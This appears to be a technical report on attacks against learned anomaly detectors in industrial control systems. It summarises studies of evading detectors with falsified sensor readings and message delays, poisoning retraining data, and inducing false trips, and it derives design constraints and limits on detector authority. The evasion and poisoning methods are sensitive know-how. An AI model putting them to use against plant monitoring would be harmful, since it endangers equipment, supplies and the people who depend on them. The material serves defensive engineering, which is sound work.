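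The same false readings also worked on two other types of neural network that the attacker had no access to. When the attacker controlled all 43 sensors, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 on one and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the other. Replacing one trained model with another therefore gives little protection if both learn from the same readings.

Averaging over all the sensors may explain part of the attacker's success. If the detector averages squared errors over n sensors and alarms above θ, one sensor can have an error as large as

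√(n × θ)

when all the others fit perfectly. Suppose the threshold corresponds to every sensor being off by 2 per cent of its range. With 82 sensors, a single one could then be off by 18 per cent. This is the error between the reading and the network's reconstruction of it, and the reconstruction can itself shift towards the false reading, so the true hidden error may be larger. Designers can close this gap by giving each safety-critical sensor its own limit as well as the shared average.

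A detector with low recall can still alert an operator to an attack. A recall of 0.12 on WADI could mean that a ten-minute attack triggers over a minute of alarms, or that the detector catches one attack in full and misses all the rest. Because recall is an average over readings, it doesn't show when the first alarm comes or what state the water system is in by then, and an operator needs to know both.

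Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. In seven hours of normal operation it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, which would be about seven a day. They then manipulated the process in five ways, for one to 22 minutes at a time, and the detector caught four. When they repeated the manipulations with false readings for all the sensors, it caught none. They simulated the false readings instead of breaking into the network, and they measured detection, not overflows or damage.

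*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on the Secure Water Treatment testbed by altering an average of only 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors. The attacker needed detailed access to the detector's internal calculations.

*Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence on physical effects, from the same testbed. The researchers changed the states of valves and pumps for a few minutes at a time and recorded the effects. Of the first 15 combinations they list, 11 had an effect, such as a rising tank level, an overdose of chemicals or an interrupted supply. One had none, and in the other three the plant was already running that way. They write in one place that a tank overflowed and in another only that it could have. They report no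 attempt to hide these changes from a learned detector, so the study can't show how far the water would have risen before an alarm.

### Attackers who change only the timing

A late message can mislead a controller even if every value in it is correct. Pasikhani and colleagues built an attacker that relies almost entirely on delay. In their testbed, an industrial PLC controls the mixing of liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank. The attacker sits between the PLC and the modules that connect it to the sensors and valves, and can briefly delay messages. One set of rules limited the delay to 150 milliseconds for a cautious attack and 400 for an aggressive one.

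Two models were trained by reinforcement learning, one to choose when to interfere and for how long, and the other to choose which messages to delay. The reward favoured disturbing the process without being detected. Both models were trained in a simulation that included its own detectors, then tested on the equipment against newly trained detectors.

These detectors were five neural networks that examined network traffic. Against random delays, their recall was between 0.84 and 0.99. The trained attacker's success depended heavily on what it knew:

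- With no knowledge of the detectors, the cautious attack reduced recall to about 0.70.
- With partial knowledge, such as the types of network in use and a sample of normal data from a similar process, recall fell to between 0.28 and 0.37.
- With full knowledge, recall was 0.1 per cent or less.

The figure of 0.70 overstates how well the detectors performed, because only about half of their alarms in that test were genuine. If attacks made up half of the test data, the detectors flagged normal traffic almost as often as attack traffic and were little better than guessing. Training the detectors on the attacker's behaviour helped, but recall against the cautious attacker with partial knowledge rose only to between 0.43 and 0.50.

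Pasikhani and colleagues ran the only evasion study here that measured an effect on the process as well as on the detector. The cautious attack caused an average error of 3 per cent in reaching the setpoints, and the aggressive one 9 per cent. A bad batch of medicine would be a loss, but the testbed's batches had no such consequences, and they report no overflow or injury. They also say the attack wears out valves, but they did not measure how much sooner a valve would fail.

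Such delays matter more in faster processes. On the example tank, the water rises by only 0.04 mm in 400 milliseconds, so delaying one reading would achieve nothing, even in the aggressive attack. A process that doses a chemical in short bursts can tolerate much less delay. The study also left out detectors based on fixed physical rules, such as a maximum time between a command and the valve's response. Pasikhani and colleagues recommend rules like these as a lightweight extra check inside the PLC.

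Ennaji and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who has no access to sensors and never tests anything on the detector. The attacker controls only the timing of their own messages, perhaps from a hacked device on the plant network. The target, a network intrusion detector, divides traffic into two-second windows and calculates a few statistics for each, such as the number of messages and the average gap between them. Sending a message slightly earlier or later can put it in a different window and change the statistics of both windows. The attacker needs to know roughly how long the windows are, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

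The tests covered 14 categories of malicious traffic from two recorded datasets and three types of model, with timing shifts of up to one second. In one dataset, re-timing hid at most 1.4 per cent of the windows that the detector had flagged as scanning, password attacks or floods of traffic. In the other, it hid between 85 and 96 per cent of the flagged windows for an attack that ties up a server with slow connections.

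Part of that success came from windows that ended up with no messages. The detector produces no record for an empty window, and the study counts this as an evasion. A monitoring system that treated an unexpected absence of messages as a warning might catch some of these cases.

Larger shifts are also easier to spot. On one category of traffic, a check for clock drift missed 92 per cent of the attack at shifts of up to 0.1 seconds, but only 34 per cent at shifts of up to one second. An earlier method called TANTRA, which Ennaji and colleagues also describe, imitated the timing of normal traffic and evaded detectors 99.99 per cent of the time on average. But the attacker first had to record normal traffic from the target network and train a model on it.

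Ennaji and colleagues worked with recordings, so they could not measure physical harm. Their attacker hides messages but not the state of the water, so a detector that reads the water level could still catch the effect of a hidden command, unless the attacker had also gained access to the sensor.

### From hidden errors to design constraints

These attacks add no new kind of unsafe control action, but they do add loss scenarios in which the detector is working and raises no alarm. Each scenario leads to a constraint that an engineer can check.

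| Loss scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The PLC keeps the inlet open above 800 mm because an intruder under-reports each rise by less than the threshold | The expected level shall come from flow meters that share no PLC, network path or password with the level sensor |
| A grid operator overloads a line because the false meter values fit the grid model | The protected meters shall be enough to determine the state of the grid without the others |
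| The operator lets a tank overfill because an intruder in one PLC rewrites every reading that would show it | At least one measurement that reveals each hazard shall reach the operator by a path outside that PLC |
| A dosing valve closes late because an intruder delays the command | A local timer shall close the valve before the extra dose becomes harmful |
| The security team gives no warning because re-timed messages leave gaps in the record | The monitoring system shall report unexpected gaps as missing feedback |

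To judge whether sensors are independent, the analyst should trace each measurement back through the component layer and ask what a single intrusion could change. Two level sensors of different makes still count as one if their values pass through the same network switch without protection. The number of sensors is a poor test of independence. WADI had 82, but many sent their data through the same PLC, and control of one PLC was enough to hide most of the attack readings.

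Margins are easier to calculate once the designer knows how fast the hidden error can grow. On the example tank with the corrected balance, the error starts at 50 mm and grows by 0.5 mm a minute. The PLC closes the inlet when the reported level reaches its upper limit, so the true level can exceed that limit by the hidden error. To keep the water below the float switch at 1,000 mm, someone has to compare the reported level with the sight glass, and correct any error, at least every

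(1,000 − upper limit − 50) ÷ 0.5 minutes

With the upper limit at 800 mm, that means a check every five hours. If the inflow meter might read 1 per cent low, the error can grow by almost 0.8 mm a minute and the interval shrinks to a little over three hours. The original detector, which allows 5 mm on every reading, would need a check every 40 minutes.

Lowering the upper limit to 700 mm extends the five-hour interval to more than eight hours, about the length of a shift. It also reduces the stored water by 150 litres, which would supply the downstream process for four and a half minutes.

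## What if the attacker corrupts the training data?

A learned detector fits its plant less well over time because pumps wear, sensors age, water temperature changes with the seasons, and technicians recalibrate or replace equipment. Engineers therefore retrain detectors on recent data, and an intruder who can influence that data can slowly change what the detector classifies as normal.

Detectors do need retraining. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector trained on 2015 data from the SWaT water treatment testbed. On normal data from 2017, it raised three to four false alarms an hour, repeatedly from the same few sensors. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on SWaT, setting the threshold so that 1 per cent of normal training readings exceeded it. Four of the five flagged about 80 per cent of the normal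 test readings.

The example tank's running balance, which allows a difference of 50 mm, similarly raises false alarms when the inflow meter reads 1 per cent high. Suppose an engineer deals with this by adding software that relearns a correction factor for the meter after every three hours of filling, based on the metered flow and the change in the reported level. This software is a trained model that learns a single number.

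Now suppose the meter is accurate and an intruder controls only the level sensor. The intruder under-reports each rise slightly, so that after three hours of filling the reading is 50 mm too low. No alarm sounds, and the software lowers the correction factor from 1.00 to 0.99. The calculated level then falls behind the actual level by 16.7 mm for every hour of filling, and the intruder keeps the reported level 50 mm below the calculated one. The hidden error, which stopped at 50 mm without retraining, now reaches 300 mm after 18 hours of filling, in less than a day. The tank then overflows if the float switch fails.

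The flow meters were independent of the level sensor until the update used one to correct the other. The correction should rely on the sight glass instead, like the balance resets.

### An attack already in the normal data

Many detectors learn only from normal operation, so somebody has to decide which records are normal. An exported file may contain an attack that nobody noticed or that somebody logged with the wrong start and end times.

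Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured the damage from corrupted training data in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026). They trained 11 detectors on SWaT data with 44 variables per reading and contaminated the training data in three ways: adding attack readings at random, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal state, or adding noise to normal readings. The added or altered readings equalled 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training set. They assumed the attacker could tamper with the training data but not with the running detector or the data used to set its threshold and test it.

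The table gives each detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine. The last column gives the largest drop in F1 under any of the 12 contaminated conditions.

| Detector | What it measures | Attack readings missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 20% | 0.881 | 0.442 |
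| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 14% | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Spread of the angles to nearby training readings | 20% | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 20% | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 23% | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 29% | 0.814 | 0.068 |
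| PCA | Error after reducing the data to its main patterns | 31% | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram | How rare each variable's value is | 34% | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from groups of normal readings | 39% | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a reading | 42% | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the normal data | 32% | 0.726 | 0.126 |

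The detectors that did best on clean data were mostly the ones whose scores fell most. Random attack readings at the 1 per cent level cut the angle-based detector from 0.874 to about 0.305 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to about 0.440. That is about 2,800 readings, or about 46 minutes at SWaT's rate of one a second. Added noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tried only one strength.

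A few attack readings in the training data can have a large effect on a nearest-neighbour detector, because it scores each new reading by its distance to similar training readings. Later readings from the same attack then have close neighbours and look normal. PCA depends on patterns across the whole dataset, which a few attack readings change less. The isolation forest got no worse, but it had already missed 42 per cent of attack readings before the training data was corrupted.

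The size of the losses probably depends on how the experiment divided the data. For most of the detectors, a random split put readings from the same attack in both the training and the test data, so many test readings could have had a near-copy among the contaminated training readings. This setup represents an intruder who repeats an attack already in the records. The contamination might help a new kind of attack much less.

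In another respect, the study may be too favourable to the detectors, because Ozbek and colleagues reset every threshold using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, which few plants have. They find that PCA and the one-class SVM offer the best balance of accuracy, stability and computational demand in these tests, but they note that the result comes from one testbed and that they did not tune all the detectors equally.

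### Poisoning over successive updates

In the contamination study, the attack readings went straight into the training set. Earlier work considered an intruder whose false readings first had to pass the detector. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined how well regularly retrained autoencoders resist this kind of poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) then showed that such attacks could succeed.

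The assumed attacker controls one sensor, whose false values reach both the PLC and the detector. The attacker also knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters and retraining schedule. The plant retrains the detector only on data that raised no alarm, so the false readings have to move gradually towards the planned attack. The retrained detector must also still accept normal operation, because a burst of false alarms would draw attention.

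The researchers tried to hide seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level. The simpler of their two methods hid all seven when the detector examined two readings at a time, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30. The method needed from one to 39 false sequences, and generally needed more when the detector examined more readings.

Most of these tests made the detector easier to fool than necessary by setting its threshold at 20 per cent of the signal's normal range. Kravchik and colleagues found that 5 per cent would have caused no extra false alarms on the SWaT data. Lower thresholds made the poisoning take longer, and low enough ones stopped it. Pairing a detector that examines short sequences with one that examines long ones also made poisoning harder. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight false sequences to poison one detector and five to poison the other, but 62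 to poison both together.

Those tests used fixed recordings, in which nothing reacts to a false reading. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, 2022) added a simulated chemical plant whose controllers do react. Four attacks each forced the plant to shut down. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After it was poisoned with four to 11 false sequences, it raised none in three of the attacks, and in the fourth it warned only immediately before the shutdown.

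The live process made the attack harder. Each false sequence disturbed the plant and could shut it down too early, so the researchers had to train two more models, one to predict the plant's response and one to predict a shutdown. A real intruder would need a similarly good simulation of the target. The attack caused only lost production, because the plant's safety limits triggered a shutdown.

The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. Poisoning sequences built for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against another type of neural network, although they shrank its residuals. In the study by Erba and colleagues, by contrast, false readings evaded networks the attacker had never seen. Changing the type of model may therefore protect better against poisoning than against evasion, but the 70 tests used artificial signals and only one alternative network.

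### Changed labels and thresholds

An attacker may be able to weaken a detector without changing how its model predicts. Suppose engineers use a week of readings to set the example tank's alarm threshold so that no more than 0.1 per cent of the residuals exceed it. A week has 10,080 readings, so about ten residuals may exceed the threshold. If an intruder freezes the level sensor for 13 minutes while the tank drains, the week includes 13 residuals of 22.2 mm. The threshold then has to be at least 22.2 mm instead of 10 mm, and the same freeze will raise no alarm in future.

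A correct label would have kept those 13 minutes out of the calculation. Someone who can edit the maintenance log could prevent this by recording the freeze as a normal test, and someone with access to the detector's settings could raise the threshold. Comparing the model file with an approved copy would reveal neither change, so the approved copy should also include the labels, the threshold and the rule for selecting data.

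A threshold change can hide a problem even when no attacker is involved. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* reports that when the 2015 detector's threshold was reset using 2017 data, its false alarm rate on 2019 data stayed low, but it no longer detected attacks well. Retraining the sensor-based model on the 2017 data gave the same result. An engineer who checked only the false alarm rate would have approved both versions.

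### Who approves an update?

An update follows the same kind of development loop that DeepSTPA adds to the control structure, but with live plant data. On the example tank, the plant engineer is the controller, who approves or rejects each new correction factor and can restore an old one. The update software, one level below the engineer, selects the data and calculates the factor. The detector, one level below the software, uses the factor.

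The engineer's process model includes the assumption that the recent data came from normal operation. Test results, alarm records, sight-glass readings, maintenance logs and reports from the security team can all support or contradict it. If updates are automatic, as in the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, most of that feedback is missing. Data are accepted for training if the detector raises no alarm, so the component under attack determines which data it is trained on.

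Two unsafe control actions follow for the engineer:

- **UCA-1:** The engineer approves a new correction factor when the level readings used to calculate it came from an intruder [H-1].
- **UCA-2:** The engineer keeps the old correction factor in service when the inflow meter has begun to read 1 per cent low [H-1].

UCA-1 could happen because the security team found the intrusion but didn't tell the engineer, or because the test data came from the same falsified records as the training data. One requirement is that any suspected intrusion shall block updates that use data from the affected period. Another is that each new version shall still detect a stored set of faults.

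UCA-2 could happen because nobody has compared the meter with another measurement. An intruder can then exploit the meter's error just as they would a poisoned correction. Refusing every update would therefore protect against UCA-1 but make UCA-2 more likely.

If an intrusion is discovered after a model update, the engineer has to be able to undo the update. Restoring last week's version isn't enough if the false readings began two months ago, so the plant needs to keep older versions, with the dates of their training data, where neither the update software nor an intruder can overwrite them. The operator on a night shift should also be able to restore the last trusted version without waiting for the vendor. The stored copies need to be checked for tampering too, because retraining tended to remove it from the models in the reactor digital-twin experiment, and stored copies aren't retrained.

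### Can a frozen model keep up with the plant?

The simplest defence is to keep a protected set of trusted data and test every new version of the model on it. A version that no longer detects the stored faults should not go into service. But the trusted data become outdated. After a pump replacement, an uncorrupted new model may fail the old tests, and engineers will have to record new trusted data while they are confident that no intruder is present.

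Engineers can also keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its output with the updated one. This comparison makes visible the combined effect of small poisoned changes that look harmless from one update to the next. A frozen model raises more and more false alarms as the plant changes, as the SWaT detector did within two years, which is a good reason not to send its alarms to the operator. The false alarms matter less if the model runs silently and an engineer reviews the differences before each update.

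Frequent updates may not improve detection anyway. Shi and colleagues compared fixed and regularly updated definitions of normal for 15 combinations of detector and dataset. They updated every hour from a 12-hour window of recent data, and paused updates when alarms were unusually frequent. They measured the chance that a detector scores a random attack reading as more abnormal than a random normal one. Updating improved this in only four of the 15 cases. In the worst case, it fell from 0.887 to 0.518, when random guessing would give 0.5.

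One reason is that the SWaT data include a ten-hour attack, which a detector can learn as normal when it is updated. Updating only where the residuals had stayed high raised the average to 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. That rule used the whole recording, so a plant could not have applied it the same way during operation. It also did poorly on short chemical batches, where updating improved results for only five of the 17 recordings it selected.

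Delaying an update gives people time to discover an intrusion, but it keeps the old model in service. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes suspending the detector's decisions after a change in the plant until retraining is complete. This prevents false alarms but leaves a gap in monitoring, which an intruder could open on purpose by imitating such a change. Waiting also may not reveal what caused the change. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes telling new normal behaviour from a real anomaly as inherently difficult whenever the two occur together.

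On the example tank, the engineer can use the sight glass to tell them apart. If it agrees with the level sensor but not with the frozen balance, a flow meter has probably drifted and the engineer can approve the update. If it agrees with the frozen balance but not with the level sensor, the reported level is wrong and the engineer should reject the data. With a daily check, the delay need only be one day. If the inflow meter reads 1 per cent high and the operator resets the balance from the sight glass after each alarm, there would be about six false alarms during a one-day delay and about 45 during a week's delay.

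## Should a learned detector be allowed to shut down or isolate equipment?

If each of the example tank's six daily false alarms also stopped a pump, the process would shut down six times a day. Designers therefore have to decide how much the detector may do on its own, as well as where its output goes.

### Five levels of authority

In this section, the example tank also has a pump that delivers the 2.0 m³/h to the downstream process. The table shows what the detector might do after an alarm.

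| Level of authority | Detector's response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Writes the alarm to a log | A few minutes for whoever reads the log |
| Alert | Sounds an alarm in the control room | The operator's attention |
| Recommend | Proposes stopping the pump and waits for approval | A stopped pump if the operator agrees |
| Act unless vetoed | Stops the pump after five minutes unless the operator cancels | A stopped pump if nobody cancels in time |
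| Act alone | Stops the pump at once | A stopped pump every time |

An "act unless vetoed" rule provides less human supervision than it appears to, because the pump stops if the operator does nothing. If the operator is away, or an intruder has blocked the alarm, the detector in effect acts alone after a five-minute delay.

*Self-Healing by design* (2026) divides automated responses to cyberattacks into three levels. At the low level, the system mainly keeps logs. At the medium level, it can make limited configuration changes but needs a person's approval for several other actions. At the high level, it acts and adapts without human involvement.

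A detector might safely increase logging by itself but need approval to stop a pump, so one autonomy grade for the whole system is too coarse. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes grading each action separately. Engineers would list every permitted action in advance, with the equipment it touches, its side effects, its maximum duration, who must approve it and how to undo it. For example, the list could include extra logging on one gateway for 30 minutes, but an entry for "block suspicious traffic" would also need to state which traffic, for how long and with whose approval. A separate safety check would block forbidden actions, such as unauthorised changes to a safety instrumented system. Low-risk, passive actions could eventually run automatically, while high-impact ones would still need approval.

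### Unsafe ways to trip, isolate or substitute

Three responses are common enough to analyse in detail. On the example tank, a trip stops the pump. Isolating the PLC cuts it off from the plant network, so it runs the tank by its own rule and nobody can reach it remotely. Switching to a substitute sensor makes the PLC use a level calculated from the flow meters instead of the level sensor's reading.

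The pump also adds a hazard. H-2 covers an empty tank, but the downstream process can now lose its water while the tank is full:

- H-3: the pump delivers no water while the downstream process needs it [L-2].

The table gives one unsafe control action of each type for each response. In every case, the detector is the controller and the float switch is again assumed to fail.

| Type | Trip the pump | Isolate the PLC | Switch to the calculated level |
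|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not stop the pump when the tank is empty, so the pump runs dry and seizes [H-3] | Does not isolate the PLC when an intruder on the network is holding the inlet open above 800 mm [H-1] | Does not switch when the level sensor has frozen during a fill [H-1] |
| Given | Stops the pump when the downstream process needs the water for cooling [H-3] | Isolates the PLC when the operator is closing the inlet remotely above 800 mm [H-1] | Switches when the sensor is accurate and the calculated level is too low [H-1] |
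| Mistimed | Stops the pump before the inlet has closed when the level is above 800 mm [H-1] | Isolates the PLC after an intruder has raised its upper limit above 1,100 mm [H-1] | Switches more than 72 minutes after the sensor freezes at 700 mm during a fill [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Keeps the pump stopped for longer than the downstream process can wait [H-3] | Keeps the PLC isolated when the inlet is stuck closed and the operator can't see the level falling [H-2] | Stays on the calculated level for over 18 hours of filling when the inflow meter reads 1 per cent low [H-1] |

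If the detector cuts off the network after the intruder has raised the PLC's upper limit, the bad setting stays in place and the operator can't correct it. The detector should therefore compare the PLC's settings with an approved copy before it isolates anything.

Several contexts in the last column describe a sensor or meter instead of the water. They still follow the rule that a context must be the true state of the process, because when a controller chooses between sensors, those sensors are part of the process it controls.

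Taking away the detector's authority removes only some of the table's entries. Somebody still has to stop a pump that is running dry, so the three actions in the "not given" row become the operator's responsibility, and the operator may be slower.

### What a needless stop can do

A nuisance trip, which is one that the process did not need, can create a hazard. Stopping is the safe choice in many plants, and engineers often treat it that way, but on the example tank it can hasten an overflow. The PLC normally closes the inlet soon after the pump stops. If the inlet has stuck open with the level at 800 mm, the running pump removes four-fifths of the incoming water and the tank takes 54 minutes to overflow. If the detector stops the pump, the level rises by 27.8 mm a minute and the tank overflows in about 11 minutes.

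Stopping or isolating a cooling circuit can damage whatever it cools. *A Digital Twin-based Approach Supporting the Calculation of Cyber-Attack Success Probability* (Manzi, Iaiani and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack on an electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. With the plant's automatic shutdown disabled, the attacker closes the cooling valve, and the temperature reaches 150 °C in about 24 minutes, hot enough to ruin the membrane. A detector that closed the same valve by mistake would start the same heating, but the automatic shutdown should then trigger at 110 °C.

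A sudden stop can also send a pressure wave through a pipe. The standard formula for the largest rise is

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in flow speed

If a valve instantly stops water moving at 1 m/s in a typical steel pipe, the pressure jumps by about 1,000,000 pascals, or ten times atmospheric pressure. This is the water's density (1,000 kg/m³) multiplied by the speed of the pressure wave (roughly 1,000 m/s) and the change in the water's velocity. Closing the valve slowly reduces the surge, so a detector's command to close it should go through the same gradual closing sequence that the PLC uses.

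A trip means the process has to be restarted, and restarts can be dangerous. The reactor at Moerdijk exploded during one. A detector that needlessly stops the process every week adds a restart every week. Isolating equipment can also move the problem elsewhere. At Natanz, closing the valves around failing centrifuges raised the pressure in the others. On a power grid, needlessly tripping a healthy line shifts its load to the remaining lines.

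### False alarms as an attack

An intruder who can't command the pump may still be able to make the detector stop it. If the detector trips the pump whenever a residual exceeds 10 mm, the intruder can cause a trip by sending a level reading 12 mm above the predicted one. Lowering the threshold to 5 mm slows a hidden attack but makes a needless stop easier to cause, because a 6 mm error is then enough.

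Causing an alarm also takes less skill than avoiding one. The intruders who hid their attacks from neural networks needed normal data to train on or detailed knowledge of the detector, but almost any sufficiently strange reading will trigger an alarm. In the control structure, every sensor that feeds a detector with trip authority is therefore an indirect command path to the pump and needs as much protection as the direct path.

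In work that CSET describes, researchers slightly changed a learned intrusion detector's data and caused many false alarms without altering the physical process. CSET expects that staff would respond by making the detector less sensitive or ignoring it, which would help a later attack.

*Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (2026) reports an attack that tripped a protection relay, a device that opens a breaker when it measures a fault. The attacker could alter messages between the measuring equipment and the relay, and knew only about that part of the substation. The attacker falsified voltages and currents to imitate a nearby short circuit, and the relay tripped without any alarm or warning that the data might be false. In another test, false measurements hid a short circuit and the relay did not trip. The relay used distance protection, an established method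 that calculates the distance to a fault from voltage and current. An attacker could also send false measurements to a learned detector that relied on the same messages.

Intruders have also tripped real plants, apparently by accident. CSET cites reports that the Havex malware, which collects information about industrial networks, triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant in 2014. In 2017, an error in another group's malware put the safety system at a Saudi oil and gas plant into its fail-safe state and briefly shut the plant down. Neither case involved a learned detector. There appears to be no public report of one tripping a working plant, so the evidence for induced trips comes from experiments.

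### A broken valve or an intruder?

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports interviews with 19 people, including testbed researchers, security experts and engineers at steel and water plants. It found that plants and their staff respond very differently to faults and attacks, and that a plant may shut down for hours after identifying an attack. If a detector mistakes a failed sensor for an intruder, it could stop a whole unit when the plant only needed a technician to fix the sensor.

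A detector with a low false alarm rate can still stop equipment needlessly. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two detectors on the SWaT water testbed that use fixed rules about how the process must behave. The researchers had seen no false alarms from one of them during normal operation. Some of the testbed's motorised valves failed occasionally, but the researchers did not count the resulting alarms as false because neither detector could tell a natural fault from an attack. That scoring is fair for a detector that calls a technician, but if every alarm isolated part of the plant, each of those valve failures could have caused a needless stop.

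In *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026) study the relays that protect large transformers. They convert the measured currents into text and train small language models to distinguish an attack from a genuine fault. Such a detector could prevent a trip induced by an attack by blocking the relay's command. But blocking a trip is also a control action, and it is unsafe if the fault is real, because the transformer then stays connected to a short circuit. Saber and colleagues recognise this and aim to keep the relay dependable during genuine faults.

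### From 0.1 per cent to 526 stops a year

At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the example tank's detector raises 1.44 false alarms a day, or about 526 a year. If each one trips the pump and a real attack happens once in ten years, fewer than one trip in 5,000 is genuine.

An obvious remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three together would be

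0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion

and the pump would stop needlessly about once in 1,900 years. But errors are not independent. A worn meter or a change in the draw affects one reading after another. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next reading has a 50 per cent chance of being another. The 526 false alarms then form about 263 separate runs. A quarter of the runs last for three readings or more, so the pump still stops about 66 times a year.

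*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) shows how misleading a false-trip rate per window of data can be. The study tested learned fault detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV power line. After a fault had been cleared, the detectors falsely signalled a trip in only about 0.12 to 0.16 per cent of the short windows they examined, but did so at least once in 11.3 to 19.1 per cent of the fault episodes. Even with independent errors, a rate of 0.12 per cent per window gives an 11 per cent chance of at least one false trip in 100 windows. An operator needs the rate per episode because one false trip is enough to disconnect the line.

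Waiting for three alarms also delays the detector by two minutes. Suppose the pump has stopped with the water at 800 mm, an intruder is blocking the PLC's command to close the inlet, and the detector can close it through a separate wire. The water rises 56 mm in those two minutes, and the tank overflows after a rise of 300 mm. If the operator also has five minutes to veto the closure, the detector acts after eight minutes, when the water is at 1,022 mm and has passed the float switch. Without the three-alarm rule, it would act at 967 mm.

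The rule works even less well against an intruder. When the intruder in the earlier example replaced the level reading with a steady 450 mm, only the first false reading raised an alarm, so a detector waiting for three alarms would never act. An intruder who wants to stop the pump only has to keep the readings abnormal for three minutes.

### A system that classifies the attack first

*Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the plant running during an attack instead of shutting it down, and puts the cost of a full shutdown at between $100,000 and $5 million. At the lowest figure, 66 needless shutdowns a year would cost $6.6 million. If a real attack came once in ten years, automatic shutdowns would have to prevent $66 million of damage per attack to break even.

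Their system, published in March 2026, has four stages:

1. A digital twin, trained on normal data, predicts each sensor reading. Its training penalises predictions that break the water balance or a standard formula for pressure loss in pipes.
2. A second model examines the last 50 residuals and chooses between normal operation, a single-stage attack (limited to one PLC's part of the network) and a multi-stage attack (which spans several).
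3. If the model is more than 80 per cent confident of an attack, a special controller takes over. It searches for commands that keep the predicted readings within safe limits, with a margin that grows with the twin's uncertainty and the estimated risk.
4. Normal control returns after 60 normal readings in a row and a further 30 seconds in which the plant stays close to the twin's predictions.

The classification has a limited effect on the response, because both kinds of attack start the same controller and a multi-stage attack mainly widens the safety margin. The system also has no category for equipment faults, so it has to label a broken sensor as either normal or an attack.

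Homaei and colleagues tested their system on recordings from SWaT, which include 36 attacks, and WADI, which include 15. On SWaT, it detected attacks in 43.7 seconds on average and 127.3 seconds at worst. Its false alarm rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for the best of four other detectors. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their system, because they trained it to separate the attack types and did not retrain the others for that task.

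A false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent is high for a system that takes control of a plant. At one reading a second, it produces about 2,850 false alarms a day. These cluster, and the rate reached 8.7 per cent in the worst hour, when staff changed setpoints at a shift change. If they were evenly spaced, one every 30 seconds, the system would never get the 60 consecutive normal readings it needs to hand back control. Raising the required confidence to 90 per cent cut the overall rate to 1.1 per cent but slowed detection to 56.2 seconds. Homaei and colleagues equate 1.1 per cent with 9.5 minutes a day, but it is nearly 16, and the rate is still above their target of less than 1 per cent.

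Recordings don't react to commands, so the controller was tested on a separately built simulator of the water flows. Across the 36 SWaT attacks, the cost of disruption was 56.3 per cent lower than with an immediate shutdown. The simulated plant recovered in 267 seconds, compared with 64 minutes after a shutdown. Without the safety margins, detection was just as good, but the rate of safety-limit violations rose from 2.1 to 8.3 per cent.

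With the margins, no serious violation occurred in the 51 attacks on both systems. Homaei and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 6.9 per cent, and they warn against treating the result as a safety guarantee. The comparison covers only attacks, so it does not measure what is lost when the controller takes over a healthy plant.

If the readings differ too much from the twin's predictions, the system hands control to a rule-based failsafe, which may shut the plant down. This precaution is sensible because the controller depends on the twin. But it also reintroduces the risk of an induced stop, because an intruder could trigger the failsafe by sending readings far enough from the predictions.

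### What CISA and its partners recommend

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It distinguishes passive systems, which only make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. A plant can put a recommendation through its normal procedure for approving changes, but problems with an active system can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic itself, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in.

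Owners should also know what error rate to expect and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. The example tank has 526 false alarms a year and one attack in ten years, which is far too many false alarms for a detector that controls the pump. CISA is firmest about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

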